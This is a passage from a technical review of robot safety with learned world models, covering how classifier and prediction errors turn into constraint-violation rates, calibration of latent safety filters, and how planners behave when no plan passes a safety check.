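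Their experiments report returns but not violation rates, so they don't show whether either change makes the robot safer. A robot that stays at its starting position doesn't hit anything, so getting it moving again will probably cause some violations that the collapsed controller avoided.

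## How classifier error becomes a violation rate

A controller's violation rate depends on its classifiers' errors, the length of the episode, the number of rollouts per plan, how extensively the planner searches and how accurately the model predicts. LS3's nominal limit of 20% risk per step therefore doesn't explain its measured violation rates. Unless a source is cited, the numbers in the examples below are invented for illustration. Assumptions of independence are stated where they apply.

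### Accumulation over an episode

Suppose that the risk of a violation is 0.2 at every step and that the steps are independent. The probability of getting through 100 steps without a violation is then 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. To keep the episode risk at 20% under the same assumption, the per-step risk p must satisfy

(1 − p)^100 = 0.8,

which gives p = 0.22%, about ninety times smaller than 20%.

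Errors at different steps are rarely independent when a controller relies on learned classifiers. Consecutive images look alike, so a classifier that misses an obstacle in one image will probably miss it in the next. In an extreme case, the lighting hides the obstacle in one run out of five, and in those runs the robot violates the constraint at every step. The per-step risk and the episode risk are then both 20%.

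The episode risk is at least the largest per-step risk and at most the sum of all of them, however the steps depend on each other. A designer who wants an episode risk of at most 20% over 100 steps can therefore set the per-step limit at 0.2% instead of 0.22% and drop the independence assumption. It is harder to infer episode risk from a measured per-step rate. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested a planner with a learned model and a learned constraint classifier in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazard zones. In one task, the robot violated a constraint at an average of 16 of the first 10,000 training steps, a rate of 0.16%. If the steps were independent, about 15% of 100-step stretches would contain a violation. But a robot that enters a hazard zone may stay there for several steps,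 so the 16 violations may come from only a few entries.

### Counting error with 20 rollouts

Now suppose that a planner simulates each plan 20 times and accepts it if at most four rollouts violate the constraint. One candidate has a true risk of 0.4 under the model, twice the permitted level. If the rollouts are independent, the probability that it passes anyway is

Σ C(20, i) × 0.4^i × 0.6^(20−i), summed over i = 0, …, 4,

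which is about 5.1%. Out of 1,000 such candidates, about 51 pass on average. This average doesn't require the candidates to be independent of each other, only the 20 rollouts of each one.

| True risk of the plan | Passes with at most 4 violations in 20 | Passes with at most 1 violation in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 39.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 5.1% | 0.05% |
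| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.002% |

One remedy is a stricter cut-off. *Parallel Randomized Algorithm for Chance Constrained Program* (2019) sets its cut-off for discarding candidates slightly below the permitted risk, because about half of the estimates may fall below the true value. The much stricter cut-off in the right-hand column removes nearly all plans with a true risk of 0.4, but also most plans with a true risk of 0.1, which satisfy the constraint. More rollouts avoid this trade-off. With 200 rollouts and at most 40 violations, a plan with a true risk of 0.4 passes less than once in ten million times, but the planner needs ten times the computation.

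Twenty rollouts do little to enforce the limit of 0.22% per step. A plan with a 1% risk, more than four times the limit, shows no violation 82% of the time. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) states that N samples can't give a high-confidence guarantee for a permitted risk of 1/N or less, unless the designer makes much stronger assumptions about the distribution. To show with 95% confidence that even one plan meets the limit, the planner would need about 1,350 rollouts without a violation. A search of LS3's size would then need nearly 7 million simulated runs per executed action instead of 100,000.

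### Selection among the plans that pass

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the classifier. Suppose a constraint classifier misses 1% of the violations in its test set and gives no false alarms. The goal lies behind an obstacle, and of 1,000 candidate plans, 900 go around it and 100 go straight through. In the model, every plan through the obstacle reaches the goal sooner than the plans that go around, so it earns a higher reward.

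On average, one of the 100 shortcuts passes the check. If the classifier's errors on them are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

Whenever the classifier labels a shortcut through the obstacle as safe, the planner chooses it, because it has the highest reward. The classifier misjudges only one candidate in a thousand, yet 63% of the searches end with a plan through the obstacle. A larger search raises this rate because it includes more shortcuts. The rate would be 10% with 10 shortcuts among the candidates and 99% with 500.

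The share of searches that go wrong also depends heavily on whether the classifier's errors are independent. The shortcuts resemble each other, and if the classifier always judged them alike, it would pass all or none of them, and only 1% of searches would go wrong. But replanning would then offer little protection, because the classifier would probably misjudge the same obstacle again at the next step. A real classifier's errors lie somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated.

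Even with a perfect classifier, the planner can also select an unsafe plan because counting violations in a limited number of rollouts can underestimate risk. If each of the 100 shortcuts has a true risk of 0.4 and a 5.1% chance of passing with 20 rollouts, at least one passes in 99.5% of searches, again assuming independence.

A classifier with a "1% test error" can also miss every unsafe state. If only 1% of the test states are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe has an error of 1% and lets all 100 shortcuts through. Liu and colleagues warn that rare violations can bias a classifier in this way. They store safe and unsafe states separately to limit the ratio between the two in training.

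The selection effect is closely related to what decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come out on top when its estimate is too high. In their example, quoted on the page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 1,000 options, it would be about 3.2.

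The same thing happens to estimates of a constraint. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that comparing estimated costs with a budget admits strategies that only appear to meet it. In one respect the shortcut example is worse than the ordinary curse. When the true values of the options are far apart, the best one usually wins despite the errors, and the disappointment shrinks, a result that Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper upholds. But the more a shortcut through the obstacle improves the planner's objective, the more certain the planner is to choose one that the classifier wrongly accepts.

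### Measured effects of a longer search

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how planners exploit the errors of published latent world models. They ran the cross-entropy method once on each problem and executed the plan from each iteration. In the Wall task, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations. It fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the cost predicted by the model kept falling. The plan from iteration 30 failed on 64 of the 122 problems the search had solved at some point.

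The effect varied across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Tian and colleagues counted failures to reach the goal, not constraint violations, so their experiments don't show how often a planner would exploit errors in a safety check. A planner that ranks plans by predicted reward should still exploit them for the same reason.

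Tian and colleagues tried to tell failing plans from successful ones by measuring the distance between each plan's predicted final state and the nearest training data. This did no better than chance, because the predicted final states of failing plans were also realistic. A controller that rejects unfamiliar predicted states would therefore accept many failing plans.

In the Wall task, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and making a second plan raised the success rate to 88%. Replanning lets an agent try again if it has stopped on the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo a collision.

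### A correct classifier applied to a wrong prediction

In the Wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the errors to the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The failing plans relied on this error and used actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 82%.

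A dynamics model that underestimates how far the robot moves can lead to a collision even if the constraint classifier is perfect. Suppose that a robot stands 20 cm from an obstacle and the model predicts that the first step of its plan will move it 12 cm forward. The classifier correctly labels the predicted state, 8 cm from the obstacle, as safe. But the step would actually carry the robot 24 cm, so it hits the obstacle. If all 20 rollouts contain the same error, the classifier may pass every one, so adding rollouts doesn't help. Replanning doesn't help either, because the collision happens before the next observation.

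A low prediction error on recorded data is weak evidence against such failures. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner's action sequences may not resemble those in the training data and can lead the model into states that are rare or absent there, where its errors are large. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that optimisation amplifies model errors because it selects the actions with the most favourable predictions. The model's error on chosen plans can therefore exceed its test error, just as the classifier's can.

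Liu and colleagues guard against model error with an ensemble of four or five networks. At each step, they count a violation if the classifier flags any network's predicted state. SAVED, by contrast, can accept a plan when one network in five predicts a collision. Liu and colleagues' optimiser discards every candidate with a predicted violation before it refits its sampling distribution, unless every candidate has one. They compared this optimiser with a standard cross-entropy method that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, averaging results over three repetitions.

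| Task | Violations in 10,000 steps, unsafe plans discarded | Violations in 10,000 steps, penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 |

Both planners used the same models and simulated plans the same way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the worst-case rule. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the refitting. Near a hazard, most of the best-scoring candidates may be unsafe, and a planner that only penalises them still includes them in the average it samples around next.

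In the Wall task, Tian and colleagues also tried penalising disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors. This raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, well short of the 82% with corrected positions, presumably because all five networks had learned from the same wrong positions. They reached 76% with a different check, which uses a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match.

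### What a test of the finished controller can establish

It is hard to calculate in advance how these effects combine. A test of the finished controller includes all of them, because it counts violations in complete episodes on the real system.

The formula that Bujarbaruah and colleagues used to accept a constraint estimate also applies here. If 299 independent episodes produce no violations, the risk of a violation in an episode is at most 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 episodes without a violation. At the pace of SAVED's knot-tying, about 50 episodes an hour, the two tests would take about 6 and 60 hours. An engineer who wants to allow one violation has to decide that before testing and run 473 episodes for the 1% limit.

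As with those constraint estimates, any change to the controller restarts the count, and repeated attempts weaken the result. The selection effect that occurs among plans also occurs among controllers. If a team tests 20 retrained versions one after another, each with a true risk of exactly 1%, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is about 64%.

The bound also depends on the distribution of starting states. An average risk of 1% could mean that one starting state in a hundred always leads to a violation, so a user who often starts there would see a far higher rate. The test episodes must also be sampled independently from the conditions of later use. If the team ran all 299 episodes on one sunny afternoon, the results provide little evidence of how the classifiers perform in winter light.

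Finally, someone or something has to detect the violations during the test. If the detector catches nine out of ten episodes with a violation, a test with no detected violations bounds the true risk at 1.1% instead of 1%. If the detector never recognises a certain kind of contact, the test doesn't bound the risk of that contact.

### A bound for a learned safe set

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, applied a related test to a learned safe set. They trained a neural network to imitate an MPC so that it could run on a cheap microcontroller. The imitation is imperfect, so they needed to know the safe set, meaning the starting states from which the network keeps the system within every constraint for the whole run.

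They first simulated 20,000 runs with the finished network and labelled each start by the outcome. From these labels they built two versions of the safe set. The cautious version is an ellipsoid that excludes every failed start, and the other is the region that a support vector machine judges safe. They then simulated 40,000 new runs and kept those that began inside the set. Let r be the share of these n runs without a violation. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far r can lie from the true probability:

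P(|r − true probability| ≥ d) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²).

The true probability of a safe run is therefore at least r − d, with confidence 1 − 2 exp(−2nd²). This bound on episode risk holds even if the model behind the original MPC is wrong, as long as the simulator represents the real system.

The two test systems were a pendulum balanced on a cart and a pair of masses connected by springs. The bounds in the last column hold with more than 99.9% confidence.

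| System | Safe set | Exact MPC's safe starts inside the set | Accepted starts that led to a violation | Lower bound on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Ellipsoid | 70.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Masses | Support vector machine | 98.3% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Pendulum | Ellipsoid | 53.3% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Pendulum | Support vector machine | 83.1% | 1.8% | 95.1% |

The support vector machine accepts many more starts but misses some violations. Because Karg and Lucia validated the set on new runs, the bound holds even if the support vector machine overfits its training data.

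Hoeffding's inequality works for any failure rate, but it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. The ellipsoid's margin of 1.5 percentage points for the masses, at 99.9% confidence, requires about 16,900 runs. If that many runs contain no violation, the formula for zero failures bounds the risk at 0.04%. The 1% bound that takes 299 episodes without a violation would take more than 18,000 episodes with this form of Hoeffding's inequality.

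Karg and Lucia describe the result as the probability that a run from a start in the set satisfies the constraints. Their simulated systems are deterministic, so every run from a given start has the same outcome. The probability comes entirely from drawing the start at random, and the bound applies to the average over the set.

That average would no longer apply if a planner used the set as a terminal constraint, because the planner would choose its end states for their reward. The most rewarding states may lie near the edge of the set, where the support vector machine is most likely to be wrong. Far more than 1.6% of the chosen states could then lead to a violation, and an engineer would have to repeat the validation with the states the planner chooses.

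## Measured errors of safety classifiers in learned world models

A latent safety filter checks one proposed action at a time, so the errors of its learned classifiers are easier to measure than those of a full planner. The action comes from another controller, such as a trained policy or a person with a joystick. The filter predicts the action's result in the latent space of a world model and allows the action if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

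### A value function in latent space

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, designed the filter for failures that are hard to write down as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. An encoder turns images into a latent state z, and a dynamics model predicts the next one. A constraint classifier l(z) returns a positive number for a safe state and a negative number for a failure. Because l doesn't show whether a failure is still avoidable, the filter also needs a value function:

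V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after an action. V(z) is the lowest value of l that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from z onward. For the car approaching a wall, let l be the distance to the wall in metres, negative beyond it. At 8 m and 10 m/s, l is 8 but V is −2, because the car needs 10 m to stop.

The filter accepts an action if V(z′) exceeds a small margin, so V serves as a safe-set classifier. LS3 learns its safe set from states on successful runs, whereas this filter learns V by reinforcement learning on rollouts generated by the world model. V can therefore accept a state from which the real robot has never recovered, but the world model's errors also carry over to V.

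Training uses a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }.

The discount can hide distant failures. Suppose that l is 1 in safe states and −1 after a crash, and that a crash in n steps is unavoidable. Then V = 1 − 2γⁿ, which is negative only while γⁿ is above one half. V therefore turns negative six steps before the crash with γ = 0.9, and about 6,900 steps before it with γ = 0.9999.

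Even a well-trained filter can misclassify an action because the observation lacks information the constraint depends on, the state is unlike the training data, or the threshold is set incorrectly. More data or a stricter threshold can fix only some of these errors.

### Information missing from the observation

In one hardware test of the original filter, a robot picked up an open bag of Skittles. The filter occasionally let one or two fall out, and it failed more severely when the bag's open end was out of view. On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the remaining failure rate to the robot's inability to see where the Skittles were inside the bag.

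*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested safety filters on the same robot with different sensors. In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. One world model received only colour images, and another also received infrared images. The filter using the infrared model lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, but the filter using the colour-only model left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

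Colour images show melted wax but not its temperature. Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image removes 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with 80% for an infrared image. Overall accuracy overstates how informative the colour images are. A simple classifier that used them was right 87% of the time, but the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe images was only 63%, and guessing would give 50%. These estimates come from about four test recordings, a tenth of the 40 available.

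A simulation shows why more recordings of the same kind don't help. A vehicle had to leave a hot region before it overheated, but colour images showed the overheating only after the vehicle had left. A colour-only filter trained on 4,000 random runs kept the vehicle inside the hot region, where no image showed damage. More runs would only have added images in which a hot vehicle and a cool one look the same.

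For the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues also trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. On a brightness scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, it intervened at 0.52 ± 0.21, compared with 0.70 ± 0.07 for the filter with infrared input. Training with infrared images helped the robot learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the robot still couldn't identify when lifting was necessary.

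In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A violation meant spilling more than five grains. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. One world model used colour images only, and another also used a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 pours made without a filter from a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so for only one sequence.

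Kim and colleagues then used these 50 spills to set each filter's threshold so that at most about 12% of spill-causing actions should pass. The colour-only filter had to block actions with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow those below 24%. Each percentage below comes from 50 trials.

| Bottle | Pours allowed, colour only | Pours allowed, colour and touch |
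|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target for missed violations, but the colour-only filter allowed pours from empty bottles hardly more often than from full ones. Letting through 14% of pours at random would have worked nearly as well. Calibration can control missed violations even when the classifier barely separates safe pours from unsafe ones, but the filter then raises more false alarms. The colour-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours, and the filter with touch blocked 40%.

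The 12% target also refers to spill-causing actions, not to runs. If half of the bottles were full and the robot tried to pour in every run, missing 14% of the spills would mean a spill in 7% of runs. To calculate the risk of a spill per run, a user therefore needs to know how often the other controller proposes a dangerous action.

### Information lost by the encoder

Sometimes the image contains the necessary information but the latent state doesn't. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball past a block in a random position. Other sensors measure the ball's position and speed, but only the camera shows the block. Whenever the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. Mootz and colleagues count an action as a hazard if it leads to contact with a wall or the block,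 either immediately or while the ball then brakes.

To test whether the latent state represents the block, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The same action was hazardous in one scene of each pair and safe in the other. A world model trained without safety labels gave both scenes nearly identical latent states. Its filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a latent state can be good enough to predict reward and still omit a variable the robot needs to choose a safe action.

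The remedy depends on how the encoder uses the safety labels. Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders: the original, one trained jointly on prediction and safety labels, and a separate one trained only on safety labels. They trained the same kind of classifier on each encoder's latent states and set its threshold to accept at most 2% of hazards.

| Encoder | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
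|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model only | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% limit to within sampling error, but the filter on the original encoder accepted 15% of the hazards involving the block. It could still meet the limit because the limit applies to the average over all hazards, most of which involve the walls. An operator mainly worried about one kind of obstacle therefore has to measure missed violations for that obstacle separately.

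Mootz and colleagues also measured how many false alarms a simple filter must raise with each encoder. They sorted the latent states into 100 groups and the actions into nine, and treated each combination as a cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every action in a cell that contains a hazard, so a cell with 99 safe actions and one hazard causes 99 false alarms. The overlap, which is the share of all safe actions that fall in such cells, was 96–97% for the original encoder, 94–96% with joint training and 44–46% for the separate encoder.

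The overlap is useful for comparing encoders, but it doesn't predict a trained filter's false-alarm rate. With 200 groups of latent states, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the original encoder and 37% for the separate one. A classifier can also distinguish actions within a group, which is why the original encoder's filter rejected only 30% of safe actions.

When Mootz and colleagues gave the classifier the exact state of the ball and the block, it still labeled 26% of safe actions as unsafe, a higher rate than with the separate safety encoder. The exact state contains everything relevant, so these false alarms must come from the classifier and its training.

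An encoder that loses safety information may be hard to spot from its prediction error. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared 60 learned encoders, and 59 kept a cart on its track. The latent model's error didn't show which encoders retained enough safety information for a useful bound. Adding a training objective that made the encoder keep safety-relevant quantities reduced the estimated information loss more than tenfold, but the estimate came from sampled runs, so it doesn't certify the encoders.

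### The cost of false alarms to a planner

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner in 150 episodes with each filter. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 samples to choose a sequence of five actions. Unlike standard MPC, it executed all five before planning again, unless the filter made the ball brake.

The ball could reach its goal in 109 of the 150 episodes. In the table below, the goal and stopping rates cover only those 109 episodes, while the contact rates cover all 150. An episode counts as stopped if 60 actions pass without the ball reaching the goal or touching anything.

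| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| World model only | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder reduced contacts from 48% of episodes to 7% without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two learned filters had even fewer contacts, but they stopped the ball in most episodes.

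The 2% limit applies to the share of hazardous actions that the filter accepts, while the 7% contact rate is the share of episodes with a contact, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated the filters on random actions, whereas a planner tends to select actions that exploit prediction errors. They leave a bound for planned actions to future work.

The results come from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two encoders. The rates may change if the planner replans after every action. It could then correct a bad plan sooner, but it would also generate more plans that the filter might misclassify.

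### States unlike the training data

In situations it hasn't learned, a world model can make realistic but false predictions, which researchers call hallucinations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) simulates a car that has to avoid an obstacle region it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, it showed the car suddenly appearing in a safe place elsewhere. A perfect constraint classifier would correctly label this predicted state as safe, although the car would actually have failed.

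Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state. If their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the transition as a failure, so V also avoids places where the world model is unreliable. The check has to consider the action as well as the latent state. In a related test with the car, a filter that checked only for unfamiliar latent states detected 56% of the unsafe states, and including the action raised this to 87%. Tian and colleagues' failing plans had similarly ended in predicted states that looked familiar.

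In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

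The last version doesn't separate random noise from a lack of knowledge. It failed slightly less often than standard UNISafe but completed fewer tasks than the robot without any filter.

UNISafe's statistical guarantee limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit missed violations. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold using held-out runs similar to the training data because they had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions. They acknowledge that predictions can also be wrong in familiar states.

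Recordings from the unfamiliar region can correct this kind of error, although collecting them may be dangerous. A stricter threshold on the constraint classifier's score may not help, because the classifier can score a hallucinated state as completely safe. A stricter threshold on disagreement helps only if the networks disagree.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car, adding a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. None of the networks had seen the slippery zone, and they all made similar predictions, so UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

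Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It uses recent differences to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest V within that radius. Larger prediction errors widen the radius to include worse outcomes, so the filter intervenes earlier.

They tested this on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Four filters each handled 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. When the images arrived ten steps (about 0.7 s) late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. In a separate simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures there when the model no longer matched the observations, but it often stalled and didn't finish the task.

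Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the globe task, there is at least a 95% probability that this happens in no more than

30% + 17/T

of the steps in an episode of length T. For 100 steps, the limit is 47%. For 24 steps or fewer, it is above 100% and has no value. Even when the radius is large enough, V may be wrong for states inside it. The proof also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, which may fail when the filter itself makes the robot perform recovery actions that the calibration data lack.

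Cao and Bansal state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee. The radius grows only after a prediction has gone wrong, which can be too late. The car on the wet road, for example, first measured the weaker brakes when it could no longer stop.

### A badly placed threshold

A designer can fix some errors by moving the threshold. In the car test with the unseen region, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones at the calibrated threshold. When Seo and colleagues loosened the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. Returning to the calibrated value would fix that error. Tightening the calibrated threshold by 0.3 raised recognition of unsafe states only to 96% and lowered acceptance of safe states to 85%.

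How many more safe actions a stricter threshold rejects depends on how well the classifier separates them from hazards. Mootz and colleagues measured this by varying the share of hazards the classifier was allowed to accept.

| Permitted share of hazards accepted | Safe actions refused, world model only | Safe actions refused, separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
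| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

The encoders are about equal at 20%, but at 0.2% the filter without a safety encoder rejects two thirds of safe actions. Its latent state hardly changes with the block's position, so a stricter threshold can prevent more collisions with the block only by also rejecting the same action when the block is elsewhere.

More calibration data makes the threshold more consistent but doesn't improve the encoder. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter on 598 hazards, one per episode, and repeated the random selection 200 times. At the 2% limit, the original encoder's filter refused between 26% and 34% of safe actions in the middle 80% of these repetitions. More calibration hazards would narrow this range without bringing the average down to the separate encoder's 16%. They would also allow stricter limits, since with 598 hazards this method can't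 support a limit below 1 in 599. On a physical robot, collecting hazards can mean causing real failures, like the 50 rice spills that Kim and colleagues used.

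## What planners do when no plan passes the safety check

Many planners with learned classifiers have no fallback policy, unlike latent safety filters. If every candidate plan fails the safety check, the planner still has to send the robot an action, and it usually takes one from a plan it has just rejected. LS3, for example, lowers its safe-set cut-off until some plan passes. In a sampling planner, the failure of every candidate also doesn't prove that no acceptable plan exists, because the planner may have drawn too few candidates to find one.

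*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a series of convex problems and gives each plan a label that helps separate these cases.

### Planning through a series of convex problems

Younger trains the world model on recorded runs only. A barrier network estimates, from a latent state z, the distance in metres to the nearest violation. Subtracting a safety margin ε from this distance gives h(z), and every step of a plan must satisfy

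h(z(k+1)) ≥ 0.95 × h(z(k)).

The robot may therefore use up at most 5% of its remaining clearance in one step. With ε = 0.2 m, a robot 1 m from a hazard may move 4 cm closer in the next step, and a robot 0.3 m away may move only 5 mm closer. The constraint partly replaces a terminal constraint, because it limits speed long before the robot reaches the hazard. The car in the braking example covers 2 m per step at 10 m/s, so even without a margin it would have to start slowing down 40 m from the wall. But there is no proof that a robot that satisfies the constraint now can keep satisfying it.

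The networks are nonlinear, so the planner approaches the problem in rounds:

1. It takes a reference plan and predicts its states with the world model.
2. It replaces each network with a linear approximation around those states. The problem is now convex, and a standard solver can find its best solution.
3. It allows the solution to break the barrier constraint by some amount, called slack, at a high price, so that a solution always exists. It also charges for moving away from the reference plan, because the approximation is accurate only nearby.
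4. It runs the new plan through the full model. If the plan achieves at least a quarter of the improvement that the approximation predicted, it becomes the next reference. Otherwise the planner doubles the charge for moving and tries again.

A network's approximation error is at most (β/2) × d² for a change of size d. Younger limits β by smoothing the networks and restricting how much each layer can amplify its input. In one example β is at most 104, so the error is at most 0.52 for a change of 0.1 and about 0.005 for a change of 0.01.

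This procedure improves a plan only locally, so its result depends on the starting plan. Younger's planner starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step, or from the result of a small search with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), whichever scores better. Like the cross-entropy method, MPPI samples action sequences, but it gives better candidates more weight when it averages them.

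### Certified, infeasible or not converged

The rounds end when the plan hardly changes, or after 40 attempts. The planner labels a plan certified if it has stopped changing and satisfies the barrier constraint at every step in the model. No small change would improve such a plan. If the plan has stopped changing but still needs slack, the planner labels it infeasible. If the plan is still changing after 40 attempts, the planner returns the last plan it accepted and labels it not converged.

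A certificate shows only that a plan is safe under the model. In one of Younger's two tasks, with a margin of zero, the planner certified 97% of its plans, yet 57% of episodes ended in a violation. Raising the margin to 0.5 m lowered the share of certified plans to 58% and the violation rate to 7%.

The infeasible label means that no acceptable plan lies near the current one, though one may exist farther away, such as on the other side of an obstacle. The label is also reliable only if the penalty on slack is large enough. Otherwise, the solver may violate the constraint to improve the objective, even when it could satisfy the constraint.

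### Comparison at equal computing time

Younger tested the planner on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, two simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals without entering hazard zones. PointGoal2 has more hazards and also forbids touching vases. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends at the first violation, so the violation rates measure risk per episode.

The comparison planners, CEM and MPPI, used the same world models and barrier as the convex planner. They drew 65,536 action sequences per round, 128 times as many as the convex planner's starting search, to match its computing time of up to about 0.7 s per action. In the main comparison of 240 paired episodes, the convex planner violated a constraint in 21% of episodes, while CEM and MPPI each did so in 25%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.0 percentage points lower to 1.5 points higher than MPPI's rate, and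 from 8.4 points lower to 1.7 points higher than CEM's, so chance could explain both differences.

The main comparison used only the two world models with an intermediate limit on amplification. Across all six models with a ten-step horizon, the differences were −0.1 and +0.7 points. These results therefore don't show that the convex method is safer. Without the sampled starting plan, it did far worse, with violations in 58% of episodes.

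It did earn more reward than the time-matched samplers with plans of 20 and 30 steps. But at 20 steps, samplers with only 512 sequences per round earned about as much in far less time. More sampling didn't make CEM safer either. Its violation rate on PointGoal1 rose from 18% to 26% when the number of sequences per round increased from 512 to 65,536. The selection effect would produce such a rise, but MPPI's rate hardly changed, and 120 episodes per rate are too few to rule out chance.

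Each configuration had only 30 episodes. If six end in a violation, the 95% interval for the true violation rate runs from about 10% to 37%. Younger also trained only one model per setting. The robot has only two controls, which makes sampling easy. The barrier network learns from measured distances to the hazards, which a robot with only a camera may not have.

### Three rules, three different plans

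In Younger's tests, CEM and MPPI rank every plan that violates the barrier below every plan that satisfies it. If every plan violates it, they rank the plans by total violation. Other planners subtract a penalty from the reward or rank the constraints by priority. The choice of rule can change which plan the robot carries out.

Suppose a delivery robot should stay at least 1 m from a person and inside a marked lane. It has three candidate plans, and none satisfies both constraints.

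| Plan | Too close to the person by | Outside the lane by | Reward | Reward minus 10 per metre of violation | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.3 m | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0.3 m |
| Small swerve | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 6 | 4 | 0.2 m |
| Wide swerve | 0 | 0.5 m | 5 | 0 | 0.5 m |

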